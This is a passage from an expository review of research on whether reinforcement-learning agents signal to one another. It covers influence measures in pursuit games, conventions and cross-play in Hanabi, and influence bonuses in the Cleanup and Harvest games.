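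The Greedy team's rise was too small to account for the trained team's 0.375 bits. But it doesn't limit how much phantom coordination there could be in the trained team, whose pursuers were better at surrounding the evader and may have driven it back and forth more often. Grupen and colleagues also scored pursuers that moved at random. This baseline helps to show how much of a score is estimation error, but not the effect of a common cause, because random pursuers don't follow the evader. A better control would compare only moments when the evader was in much the same position and moving in the same direction.

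Pincer shows that the score can also be too low. Its pursuers take their team-mates' positions into account at every step, yet its score also stayed at or below 0.15 bits.

Grupen and colleagues also counted high-influence moments, steps when instantaneous coordination was above its average for that chase. These made up 10–15 per cent of steps in most cases but nearly 30 per cent for the trained team at low speeds. The researchers took the increase as further evidence that pursuers made split-second decisions based on one another's movements.

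The share of steps with above-average influence is a poor measure of how strong the influence is. If influence is 0.1 bits on nine steps out of ten and 1 bit on the tenth, only 10 per cent of steps are above the average of 0.19 bits. If influence varies evenly around its average, about half of the steps are above it, however weak the influence. A rise from 10 to 30 per cent therefore suggests that influence became less concentrated in rare bursts. This could happen if the pursuers adjusted to one another continuously, or if they were all following a zigzagging evader.

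The trained pursuers most likely had rough roles and also used their team-mates' positions as cues. The improvement in captures is hard to explain if they ignored what they saw of one another. But signalling would require that a pursuer's movements developed because of their effect on a team-mate, and nothing in the experiment shows this.

### High rewards with little sign of influence

Barton and colleagues had already tried to deal with the common cause in 2018. They used three predators and one prey in a walled two-dimensional arena. The prey's maximum speed was 25 per cent higher than the predators' and its maximum acceleration 33 per cent higher, so a single predator could seldom catch it. All three predators earned a reward whenever any of them touched the prey.

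The predators learned with multi-agent DDPG (MADDPG). During training, each agent's critic received information about every agent's state and actions, but each agent acted separately. Barton and colleagues compared these predators with others that followed two fixed strategies. Chasers accelerated straight towards the prey. Springs did the same, but simulated spring forces also linked their positions and velocities, so they were coordinated by design. The prey used MADDPG in every condition.

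After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded ten longer episodes of 2,000 steps for each strategy. The mean reward per episode was 1.85 for Chasers, 4.29 for Springs and 13.70 for the trained predators. The paper calls these values log-scaled but also describes the trained predators' advantage as roughly tenfold. The tenfold description fits better if the values are ordinary averages, since 13.70 is about 7.4 times the Chasers' 1.85.

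Barton and colleagues then used convergent cross mapping to test whether the predators influenced one another. To keep the shared prey from confounding the result, they replaced one predator's movements with those of a simulated double pendulum, which swung chaotically and did not pursue the prey. They checked whether the other predators' paths contained traces of the pendulum's motion.

The Springs' paths clearly influenced one another, while the Chasers' score was indistinguishable from zero. The trained predators' score may have been slightly above the Chasers', but Barton and colleagues considered the difference too weak to draw a conclusion. The predators that earned the most therefore showed almost no sign of influencing one another, while the clearly coordinated Springs earned less than a third as much.

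A prey that avoids the pendulum could pass the pendulum's influence on to the other predators, as the evader can on the torus. The Chasers are a control for this because they followed the prey closely. The method detected no influence on them, so the Springs' high score is unlikely to have come through the prey.

The result for the trained predators is less certain. They had never encountered a partner that took no part in the hunt, so they may have stopped responding to this one as a team-mate. They might also respond to one another only in the last moments before a capture, in which case a recording of 2,000 steps would contain few examples. They could still have coordinated through fixed roles.

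In a follow-up paper, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) stated the result more strongly, describing the measured coordination as almost indistinguishable from that of agents programmed to act independently. They proposed adding the cross-mapping score to the training objective, but expected that maximising it would make agents oscillate together and neglect the task.

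Differences in predator speed and arena walls may explain why the two pursuit studies seem to disagree. Barton and colleagues' 2018 predators moved at 0.8 of the prey's maximum speed and could trap it against walls. On the torus, which had no walls, high-influence moments increased most clearly at speeds of 0.7 or below. The 2018 predators may therefore have had less need to watch one another. The studies also used different learning methods and measures, so speed is only one possible explanation.

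### Shifting a team-mate's apparent position

Neither study changed what a trained pursuer saw of its team-mates while keeping everything else the same. *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024) describes experiments from 2019 and 2021 that did. One used three predators and one prey, trained with MADDPG. The other used two reconnaissance agents that had to enter a zone defended by a gun turret before the turret hit them.

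For each time step, the researchers took the observation that a trained agent received and shifted the recorded position of one team-mate. They fed the altered observation to the agent's network and compared the resulting velocity with the original one. For each predator, they shifted each of its two team-mates by five different amounts, horizontally, vertically or both. This gave 30 altered observations per step, and they discarded any that put the team-mate outside the arena.

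Because the rest of the observation stays the same, the edit tests for positive listening much more directly than instantaneous coordination does. Zaroukian and colleagues conclude that it can measure how strongly one agent's movements affect another's in both tasks.

Their score has weaknesses, however. For each direction of movement, they calculate

100 · (v − v′) / v,

where v is the original velocity and v′ the velocity after the shift, and then average the horizontal and vertical results. The two can cancel. If a shift lowers one component by 40 per cent and raises the other by 40 per cent, the average is zero even though the agent has clearly responded. The percentage also becomes very large when the original velocity is close to zero, so the researchers removed extreme values. The length of the difference between the two velocity vectors would avoid both problems.

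The altered observations also need a better comparison, because almost any network will respond a little when one of its inputs changes. Positions taken from other chases would be more realistic, since checking that a team-mate is still inside the arena doesn't ensure that the formation could occur in a real chase. Even a strong response would show only that the agent used the position as a cue, because the test doesn't examine why the team-mate moved there.

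No pursuit study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed team-mates' apparent positions in this way, although one may exist.

### Predators that gathered without teamwork

More recently, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026, under review) replaced whole partners instead. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* describes training two predators and two prey on small grids. The agents used Q-learning, which here stored action values in a table with an entry for each arrangement of the four agents. Each agent had its own table in independent Q-learning, while each team had a single table of joint actions in central Q-learning.

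The study tested whether a pair achieved more than its members' separate contributions:

G = C(A, B) − C(A, R) − C(R, B) + C(R, R),

where C is the number of captures per step, A and B are the trained predators, and R is a predator that moves at random. G is zero if each trained predator adds the same number of captures whoever its partner is.

On the 5×5 grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators in 20 of the 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina limit. But in 21 combinations they were less likely to be on opposite sides of the prey, and G was reliably positive in only two. Those two gains disappeared when the agents stopped taking occasional random moves. Atif and colleagues point out that two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern. On an 8×8 grid, they found no coordination by their definition.

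They also measured the mutual information between the two predators' moves in the same situation and subtracted a shuffled baseline. They had hoped this would reveal coordination through movement, but it rose whenever both predators reacted to the same situation. One cause was that, when several actions had equal value, one version of the program always chose the first in the list, a move to the right. In all 12 combinations of learning method and setting on the 8×8 grid, predators that did this scored higher on this measure than those that broke ties at random, yet they did not coordinate in any of them. Two pursuers can therefore appear to influence each other because they share a default action, even when the prey is not the cause.

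The largest reported gain from hunting together came from a version of central Q-learning in which both predators took the best joint action. With faster prey and unlimited stamina on the small grid, this reduced the capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. G was positive, and the predators were more often on opposite sides of the prey. But a single Q-table chose both moves, so neither predator needed information from the other. Useful teamwork can therefore make G positive even when the predators don't communicate.

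In this study, predators caught prey together least often when they were slower than the prey, whereas the torus team's influence scores were highest when the team was slowest. An important difference between the tasks is that a predator on the grid could capture prey alone, so it had less reason to wait for a partner. Atif and colleagues built a version that required two predators for each capture but did not run it.

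### Coordination without a chase

Another way to test a common-cause explanation is to remove the cause. Li, Li and Zhao (2023) did this in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, with prey that had learned to move in flocks. They trained three predators and ten prey together. Prey received a reward of −1 when caught and predators received +1, with a small penalty for effort. There was no reward for staying close or facing the same way.

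Li and colleagues measured alignment as half the length of the sum of two neighbours' heading vectors, which is 1 if the neighbours face the same way and 0 if they face opposite ways. Random headings give an average of about 0.64. Alignment among the prey rose from 0.65 to about 0.82 during training, and it reached about 0.96 within an episode with trained agents.

Li and colleagues ran the trained prey without predators and found that they still aligned closely, so they didn't need to be fleeing the same predators to move in the same direction. But all the prey ran copies of one network, so they could have shared a preferred heading, much as the grid predators shared a preference for moving right. Changing what each prey saw of its neighbours would show whether they were responding to one another or only shared a habit.

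An experimenter could replay a recorded evader path that does not change in response to the pursuers. This would still give the pursuers something to chase, but one pursuer's movements could no longer affect another through the evader. Because all the pursuers would be following the same path, their movements could still be correlated without any signaling. To test whether one pursuer responds to another, the experimenter would also have to change what it sees of the other.

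Some evolved robots signal with their positions in tasks without prey. In Quinn's 2001 experiment, pairs of robots evolved so that when one came close, the other backed away and took the lead. De Greeff and Nolfi later studied implicit and explicit communication in groups of evolved robots, using the position-based definition of a signal that Grupen and colleagues adopted.

Shibuya et al. reproduced Quinn's model and questioned whether its robots had really communicated. Quinn had mentioned different types of robot in the population, and a leader paired with a follower did better than two robots of the same type. Such robots' controllers could have fixed their roles in advance, so they would not have needed to settle them by moving. This objection does not apply to the exchange Quinn analysed in detail, because both robots had the same controller. That exchange is therefore stronger evidence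 of communication than the number of runs in which a pair learned to travel together.

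## Do card-playing agents give their moves agreed meanings?

The pursuit experiments are hard to interpret because every movement also changes the chase. Card games avoid much of this problem because their rules specify exactly what each player can see and what each move reveals. Anything else a partner learns must come from the choice of move. Most of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot describe every card and do better if their moves carry extra meaning.

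### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team builds a pile for each colour in ascending order and scores a point for each card it adds, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses up one of eight tokens and must truthfully identify all of a team-mate's cards of one colour or number, for example by saying that the second and fourth cards are red. Discarding a card recovers a token. Playing a card that doesn't fit loses the team one of its three lives, and the team scores zero if it loses all three.

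In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to identify both the colour and the number of all 25 cards the team needs.

A hint's literal content is explicit communication, since a hint's only function is to convey it. A convention can add a second meaning. For example, a hint about red cards could also mean "play your newest card", even if that card is not red. Players can give plays and discards added meanings too. Bard and colleagues call all these added meanings implicit communication, because the information comes from why a player chose a move and not from what the move does. They use the term loosely, since it covers both ordinary moves that also inform a partner, such as plays and discards, and coded hints, which send a second message through a channel that already exists for messages.

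Experienced human players build long inferences on these meanings. In a move called the finesse, one player hints at a team-mate's 2 as if it were playable, although the 1 of that colour has not been played. The player whose turn comes in between sees that the 2 would fail and concludes that the hint makes sense only if they hold the missing 1, usually as their newest card. They play that card without having seen it, so one hint token leads to two played cards.

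### A belief that every player can calculate

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to help agents discover conventions of this kind. Their method, which first appeared in 2018, maintains a public belief: a set of probabilities for the hidden cards based only on what everyone knows. Each turn has four steps:

1. Every player calculates the same public belief from the hints so far, the cards on the table and everyone's past moves.
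2. A shared network uses this belief to pick a complete rule for the player about to move. The rule names one action for each hand that this player might see the partner holding. The choice of rule is partly random, but the players share the same random seed, so they all know which rule the network has picked.
3. The player looks at the partner's actual cards and makes the move that the rule prescribes for them.
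4. All the players work out which hands would have led to that move. They eliminate the others and rescale the remaining probabilities.

If h is a possible hand, u the move and r the rule, the last step is

P(h | u) ∝ 1[r(h) = u] · P(h),

where the term in brackets is 1 if the rule prescribes u for hand h and 0 otherwise.

If the sender's rule in the two-door game is to step towards the prize, a step to the right raises the probability that the prize is behind the right-hand door from one half to 1. If the rule is always to step left, a step to the left leaves that probability at one half, because the sender would have stepped left wherever the prize was.

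Under the Bayesian Action Decoder, the players explore by trying out whole rules that all of them know, so a receiver that has learned to open the likelier door can use a code the first time the sender tries it. This removes much of the joint exploration problem that ordinary learners face, since they try one random action at a time and their partners can't tell what it was supposed to mean. But the players must have the same network and random seed, because the calculation in step 4 gives the wrong answer for a partner that follows any other policy.

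A two-player game of Hanabi begins with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible combinations of hands, too many to list. Foerster and colleagues therefore tracked separate probabilities for each card and estimated the effect of each move from a sample of 3,000 possible hands in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

Under scoring that lets a team keep its points after losing its last life, the finished agent averaged 24.17 points over 100,000 two-player games and reached the full 25 in 58.6 per cent of them. Under the official rule, it averaged 23.92. Two ordinary recurrent networks, which had to learn for themselves what moves implied, averaged 23.62 and 23.92 under the more generous scoring. The explicit calculation helped, but agents could reach a high score without it.

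### What the moves conveyed

Foerster and colleagues measured how much the players learned from one another's choices by comparing two beliefs about the same cards in the same games. One belief used only literal hints and card counts, and the other also included the update from step 4. They scored each belief by its cross entropy with the true hand, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the belief gives to the card actually there. A lower value means that the belief is closer to the truth. Including the update reduced the cross entropy by about 40 per cent.

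The comparison of cross entropies directly supports only the claim that conventions remove 40 per cent of the uncertainty left after hints and counting. The paper also describes this result as 40 per cent of the information coming through conventions, which is a different quantity. A card drawn from the full deck has about 4.6 bits of uncertainty. Suppose that hints and counting reduce this to 2 bits, and the choice of moves reduces it to 1.2. The choice of moves has then removed 40 per cent of the remaining uncertainty, but supplied only 0.8 of the 3.4 bits learned, or just under a quarter.

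Conventions may not account for all of that reduction, because the update uses anything a move reveals about the hidden cards, including cues. For example, a player that truthfully hints at a useful card's colour, simply because the partner needs to know it, also reveals that the card is probably useful. The figure is still much better evidence of communication than the influence scores in the pursuit studies. Players cannot see their own cards, so those cards cannot be a common cause of both players' moves, just as the prize could not be in the two-door game.

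In the clearest convention, an agent gave a hint about red or yellow, and its partner played its newest card on the next move in over 80 per cent of cases. The newest card is usually the one its holder knows least about, so using a single hint token to make it playable is very efficient. Foerster and colleagues found that all of their best agents used two colours this way.

The evidence for a convention is weaker for white and blue hints, after which the partner discarded its newest card in over 25 per cent of cases. The agents already tended to play and discard their newest card, so this figure should be compared with the discard rate after other hints. Even the red and yellow result doesn't separate the convention from the hint's literal meaning, because the newest card is sometimes red. A cleaner test would take cases in which the newest card is not red, replace the red hint with another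 legal one and check whether the partner still plays the card.

These coded hints were almost certainly signals and not merely cues. A hint uses up a token and does nothing except inform, so training can favour it only through its effect on the partner.

Plays and discards are harder to classify because they also advance the game. Foerster and colleagues report that an agent sometimes tried to play an unplayable card to inform its partner. Because such a move loses a card and a life, it may well be a signal, whether or not it was intended. But the paper gives no count of these moves, and a failed play can also be a gamble. Later agents that learned nothing from their partners' choices also played unidentified cards late in the game when they had lives to spare. To show that a failed play was a signal, a researcher would have to check that the public belief already ruled out the card as playable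 and that the play changed what the partner did.

David Wu, who wrote a strong Hanabi program called FireFlower, reviewed a sample of the agent's games for Foerster and colleagues. He noticed that players protected a team-mate's newest card so reliably that if a player did almost anything else, the team-mate concluded that the card was neither a 5 nor the last copy of a card the team still needed. In one game, a discard implied that a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, although the partner had no immediate use for this information.

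Wu saw few other examples of plays and discards with meanings attached, and he suggested that players need these moves too often to reserve them for particular messages. If a discard meant that the partner held a red card, a player could not safely discard when the partner had none. Most of the conventions he could identify were attached to hints, the one kind of move that the rules set aside for communication. Hanabi agents do inform one another through their plays and discards, but they seem to rely mainly on hints.

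### Exploration noise

Most reinforcement-learning agents do not explore whole rules. They usually take the greedy action, the one they currently rate highest, but with probability ε they pick an action at random. The chance of seeing action u from a player that sees hand h is then

P(u | h) = (1 − ε) · 1[u = g(h)] + ε/K,

where g(h) is the greedy action and K is the number of available actions. The last term is the same for every hand. A partner that sees the action can no longer rule out any hand completely, because the action might have been random.

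Random exploration reduces the reliability of rare signals most. A two-player game of Hanabi has 20 possible actions. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a player would greedily choose a particular hint for only one in a hundred of the hands it might see. When that hint appears, the probability that the partner holds one of those hands is only about 0.65. For a hint that fits one hand in five, the probability is 0.98.

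Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a simple way to keep random exploration from obscuring what a move signals. During training, the partner sees both the action the player took, which may have been random, and the greedy action the player would have taken without exploring. Only the first affects the game, but the partner can use the second to infer, without noise from exploration, what the player saw. When training ends, exploration stops and the two actions become identical, so the finished agents need no extra channel.

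The first test of the method was a small game in which two players each receive a card marked 1 or 2. The first player chooses one of three actions, and the second sees that action and its own card before choosing. If both always choose their second action, they earn 8 points without communicating. If the first player's action reveals its card and the second responds correctly, they can earn 10 points every time. Ordinary learners averaged about 9.5 points over 100 training runs, and learners that also saw the greedy action averaged 9.97.

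Hu and Foerster tested their method in Hanabi by comparing its average score over 13 training runs with that of a similar agent that lacked the greedy action. The method made little difference with two players (23.87 against 23.83) and none with three, but with five it raised the average from 21.18 to 22.06.

Later work reduced the importance of this result. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with a faster training system that produced far more games. Agents that did not see the greedy action averaged 24.27 points with two players and 24.32 with three, while those that saw it averaged 24.26 and 24.24. Exploration noise had slowed learning, but with enough data agents could score just as well without seeing the greedy action. The training system also ran games in parallel at exploration rates from 10 per cent down to practically zero, so many had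 almost no noise. The 2021 comparison did not include five players, where the original benefit had been largest.

### Partners from separate training runs

All of these scores come from self-play, in which agents play only with copies of themselves or the partners they trained with, so the scores don't show how much a team relies on private conventions. Cross-play tests this by pairing agents from separate training runs that used the same method. The cross-play gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score.

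In the two-door game, one pair might learn that a step to the right means the right-hand door, while another pair might learn that it means the left-hand door. With a penalty of 0.4, either pair averages 0.8 in self-play. A sender from one pair and a receiver from the other never find the prize and average −0.2. If training runs split evenly between the two codes, the cross-play average is 0.3, less than the 0.5 a pair could earn without communicating.

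In 2019, Bard and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi. They tested the ten best agents from separate runs of a method that, like DDPG, trains a critic alongside the policy. The agents scored 20 or more in two-player self-play, but their scores fell sharply when they played with one another, and some scored close to zero with every other partner.

The agents' habits suggested why. One used colour hints to indicate that its partner could discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card its partner should play. If one partner follows the first rule and the other follows the second, the team will soon lose its lives. The official scoring exaggerates the failure, because a team that has played 15 cards correctly still gets zero if it loses its third life. The gap in points is therefore a poor guide to how much information the partners failed to pass.

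Hu and colleagues later compared several training methods, including the Simplified Action Decoder. The table gives the agents' average two-player scores. The last column shows their scores when paired with a network trained to imitate people, using about 240,000 games from a website.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 | 0.83 |
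| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 2.37 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 0.07 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 0.17 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 0.34 | 16.76 |

The agents in the first row came from an earlier study and had a different network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others. But a difference of more than 20 points is far too large for the design alone to explain, because these agents did almost as well in self-play as the best of the others.

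### What a cross-play gap can and cannot show

Agents can score worse with partners from other training runs than in self-play even when they do not communicate. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose one of two actions at the same moment and earn 1 point if their choices match. Neither can see the other's choice or knows anything that the other does not, so no information passes between them. One training run may settle on the first action and another on the second. Both pairs earn 1 in self-play, but a player from one run earns nothing when paired with a player from the other. Pursuers with fixed roles could show a similar gap if two agents from different runs both expected to take the left flank.

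An unfamiliar partner can also lead an agent into situations it never encountered in training. Bard and colleagues tried to pair their learning agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program that assumes its partners follow the same rules. SmartBot crashed every time because the learning agents made moves it treated as impossible. Even with simple repairs, the pairs scored zero. A neural network usually won't crash in such situations, but its choices may be just as useless.

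In Hanabi, conventions are the most likely explanation for most of the gap. The gap alone would not be enough to show this, but the public belief shows that moves carry information about hidden cards, and agents respond differently to the same hint in different runs.

Agents may have conventions even when the gap is small. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) trained five separate copies of Rainbow, a method that learns a value for each action. The agents scored 17.79 to 19.19 in self-play and 18.30 to 19.33 when paired with agents from different runs, so there was no gap. Yet the same agents played very poorly with simple rule-based programs that acted mainly on the literal content of hints.

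The Rainbow agents had apparently all learned the same convention. Bard and colleagues had noticed that such agents mostly gave hints about numbers, typically to indicate that the newest card was playable. They suggested two reasons for the agreement. Rainbow remembered only the last action, which limited the conventions it could learn. It also explored so much at first that nearly every early game scored zero, so separate runs may in effect have started from the same values. Cross-play between runs of one method therefore reveals only the conventions that vary between runs. Finding the others requires partners that learned differently.

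### Removing arbitrary labels

Other-Play, a training method from 2020, prevents agents from building conventions on labels that can be swapped without changing the game. Hanabi's five colours are such labels, because swapping red and blue on every card would leave the rules and the best possible score the same. The designer gives the learning algorithm a list of these symmetries, and the algorithm requires each agent to behave the same way after any relabelling.

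If an agent treats a red hint as an instruction to play the newest card, it must treat a blue hint the same way once the two colours are swapped, and likewise for every other colour. It can no longer give red a meaning of its own, so two training runs can't give contradictory meanings to red and blue. This is largely why Other-Play reduced the gap in the table to 2.37 points without lowering the self-play score.

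Other-Play does not remove every convention. Canaan and colleagues point out that agents could still learn that any colour hint means the partner should play its fifth card, because this rule treats all colours alike. Most Other-Play agents came to use number hints to indicate playable cards, but the agent from one of the 12 original runs relied on colour hints and was the worst partner for the others. When Hu and colleagues trained an agent to prefer colour hints, Other-Play agents scored 4.05 with it, compared with 22.81 with a typical agent that preferred number hints.

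Other-Play can also remove a useful signal. In the two-door game, swapping the doors while leaving the steps alone changes none of the rewards. A sender that must behave the same way after this swap cannot let its step depend on where the prize is, so the receiver has to guess. Two people would probably do better, because they would expect a step to the right to mean the door on the right. That expectation comes from outside the game's rewards, so a method that uses only the rewards does not take it into account.

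### Agents that ignore what a choice implies

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, first trains agents that infer nothing from a partner's choices, then adds inference back one step at a time.

The method begins with a fixed policy, π₀, and trains a new one, π₁. At each turn, the agent chooses the best action on the assumption that π₀ made all the past moves and that π₁ will make all the future ones. The value of a position to player i is

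V(τᵢ) = E[ V^π₁(τ) ], with τ drawn from P(τ | τᵢ, π₀),

where τᵢ is everything the player has seen and done, and τ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. The player averages over the histories that would be plausible if π₀ had been playing.

At the first level, π₀ picks its moves at random. A random player is equally likely to give a red hint whatever its partner holds, so the choice of that hint reveals nothing. The hint's literal content is still informative, because the rules force even a random player to point out the right cards. The player therefore removes hands that contradict a hint from the public belief, but infers nothing from its partner's choice to give that hint.

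The agent still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the hints' literal content from then on. An agent that learned only the best response to a random partner would not learn to give such hints, because it would expect the partner to ignore them.

Before training the agent, Hu and colleagues built another network that predicts a player's hidden hand from what the player has seen, assuming that π₀ made the earlier moves. At each turn in training, the program draws a hand from these predictions, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply as if that hand were real, and updates the agent using the simulated result. Any hidden meaning a hint had in the real game doesn't affect these updates, so the agent cannot learn it.

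In a small game that shows the effect, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns half a point. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. In self-play, agents learned to use the light as a code and earned 10 points. The light came to mean a cat in about half of ten training runs and a dog in the others, so pairs from different runs either won 10 points or lost 10. The first-level agents ignored the light, removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner.

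In two-player Hanabi, the first-level agents averaged 20.92 points out of 25, and pairs from different runs did almost exactly as well. In over 60 per cent of cases, the agents knew both the colour and the number of a card before playing it. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 24.27 on the same training system, which suggests that giving moves agreed meanings adds a little over 3 points.

That difference includes more than the value of conventions. First-level agents ignore everything a partner's choices imply, so they cannot use cues either. They also only approximate the best possible play without inference, and better training might narrow the difference. Still, unlike the pursuit studies, they provide a strong team whose members demonstrably do not read meaning into each other's moves.

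At the next level, the first-level policy becomes the new π₀, so the agent interprets past moves as if a first-level player had made them. Such a player gives hints about useful cards and doesn't usually pass up a good move, so its choices are informative. By the fourth level, the average score had risen to 24.10, with a cross-play gap of only 0.34. These agents had conventions, but separate training runs arrived at nearly the same ones because each level builds on the one below.

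Hu and colleagues also traced where the conventions came from. First-level agents gave either a colour hint or a number hint first, depending on which was more likely to leave the partner with a card it knew was playable. They did not choose the order to convey anything more. Second-level agents learned to read the order as a cue and could then choose their own hints with that reading in mind. Later levels reinforced and elaborated the pattern. Biologists describe the same route from cue to signal for a dog's bared teeth, but here the researchers controlled each step.

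The theory guarantees that off-belief learning reaches a single solution only when players take turns. In the game where two players choose simultaneously, it is the same as self-play and can settle on either action. Even in the game with the pet, higher levels began to differ between runs because some situations were so rare that the agents estimated them poorly.

### Unfamiliar partners

By 2021, this approach had raised agents' scores with the human imitator. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder averaged less than 1 point with it, Other-Play agents 8.55 and fourth-level agents 16.76. Even the fourth-level agents scored well below the average of about 21 that the imitator reached with a copy of itself. The imitator was also only a substitute for people, who can notice that a partner plays differently and adjust.

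More recent work has focused on such partners. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, by Dizdarević and colleagues (2025), tests Hanabi agents with stand-ins trained on a large collection of human games. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, by Sudhakar and colleagues (2025), describes an agent that reads the game state as text, handles games of two to five players and can cooperate with agents that learned by other methods.

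An agent may score well with a stranger because it relies on literal hints or because it has a convention that the stranger happens to share. It may also work out the stranger's conventions as they play, which off-belief learning does not attempt. Bard and colleagues proposed letting an agent watch ten games between its future partners before joining them, although none of the agents they tested could use these games. The same setup could help distinguish between the explanations. A researcher could show the agent ten games by a team that uses red hints to mean "play", then ten by a team that uses them to mean "discard", and check whether its response to an identical red hint changes. An agent that relies on literal content or a fixed convention would respond the same way both times.

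## What happens when agents are rewarded for influencing or informing each other?

The Hanabi agents earned reward only for playing cards, so they developed conventions because these raised the score. Other researchers have added a second reward for influencing or informing a partner. This can help with the joint exploration problem, because a sender may have a reason to signal before its partner has learned to respond.

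When agents signal after training on the task reward alone, the signal probably helped them with the task, and it shows that signalling emerges spontaneously. It doesn't show this if the agents also earned a bonus for signalling, because they may have learned the signal for the bonus. The action counts as a signal in both cases, since training favoured it for its effect on an observer.

### A bonus for changing what others do

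In 2018, Jaques and colleagues tested a bonus for influencing other agents, using groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game that Grupen also used, agents can't pick apples while they are cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so a group that picks too many ruins its own supply. Each agent sees only part of the map and gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. It can fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50. Agents keep their own rewards, so each gains in the short term by letting others do the cleaning or limit their picking.

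Some of the agents, the influencers, earned

r = αe + βc,

where e is the reward from the game, c is the causal influence of the agent's action on the other agents' action probabilities, and α and β are weights. The other agents received the influencers' actions as an input.

The researchers compared these groups with ordinary agents, which had neither the bonus nor the extra input, and with agents that received the others' actions but earned no bonus. The second comparison separates the effect of the bonus from that of the extra input. For each condition, they searched for the best training settings and then ran five random seeds. Seeing the others' actions helped, and the bonus raised the group's total reward significantly further in both games. Agents with the bonus finished with totals of 190 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary agents.

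In Harvest, the researchers left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the other agents can then preserve the supply more easily, which makes the total misleadingly high. Agents trained with the bonus also scored higher on an alternative measure that penalised unequal rewards.

A higher total does not show that the agents were signalling. In a separate test, one agent could either release a partner from a box or keep collecting apples. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence bonus opened it in 88 per cent of episodes. Opening the box helps the partner by letting it reach the apples, whether or not the partner learns anything from the action.

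### The agent that stood still

The evidence for signalling comes from episodes played by high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group with a single influencer, the other agents wandered around while waiting for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was pursuing an apple. Once, it headed for an apple that a partner could not see, and the partner's action probabilities changed. Another time, it turned away from the apple patch, and an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared. Jaques and colleagues describe these movements as a binary code for whether apples were present, and report a similar effect in Harvest.

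Any agent that goes after apples provides a cue, so standing still when there are none is the more interesting behaviour. Suppose apples are available half the time and an agent always moves when they are. If it also moves 80 per cent of the time when there are none, its movement provides only about 0.11 bits of information about the apples, compared with a full bit if it always stands still when there are none.

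The influence bonus is a more likely explanation for the influencer standing still than the training bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The bonus for unpredictability was about one-seventh as large in the best influence setting for Cleanup as in the comparison groups, which could make agents wander less. But the other agents in the influencer's group kept wandering, presumably with the same small bonus.

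However, an agent can earn the influence bonus without being informative. Suppose the receiver in the two-door game always opens the door on the side the sender steps towards. If the sender ignores the prize and tosses a coin to choose its step, its influence is 1 bit, the same as if it always stepped towards the prize. With a penalty of 0.4, the random sender and its partner average 0.3 from the game, less than they would earn if the sender took the free step and the receiver guessed. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the general point that agents earn this bonus whether or not their influence benefits anyone. Jaques and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways.

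A receiver that learned only from the game's reward would gain nothing by following the sender's random steps, so the sender would eventually lose its influence. Influence is therefore better evidence of useful information when the receiver learns only from that reward.

The partners in Cleanup may have had another reason to react to the influencer, because in the best training setting for that game, influenced agents also earned a bonus for being influenced. The group in the case study probably trained with that setting, since both had a single influencer. If so, a partner could have earned the bonus by reacting to the influencer's movements in any way. The researchers report that the partner's action probabilities changed, but not whether it then collected the apple. Influenced agents earned no such bonus in the best Harvest setting, so a detailed analysis of those groups would provide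 stronger evidence.

The partners also received the influencer's action as an input, even when the influencer was outside their view. This is close to a message channel, except that the influencer could not send anything without also acting in the game.

The case study shows that an informative pattern of movement can develop with an influence bonus and a direct feed of actions. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers selected the episodes and did not count the pattern across runs. They also do not report whether any agents that saw the others' actions but earned no bonus learned to stand still, which would help to show whether the bonus was necessary.

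### Influence through messages and predictions

Jaques and colleagues also ran an experiment with an explicit channel, in which agents earned the influence bonus for their messages. Agents learned how to move only from the game's reward, so a listener had no reason to respond to useless messages. Across 100 combinations of training settings and seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The correlation could also arise because some groups learned better in general, and it is evidence about explicit messages rather than movement.

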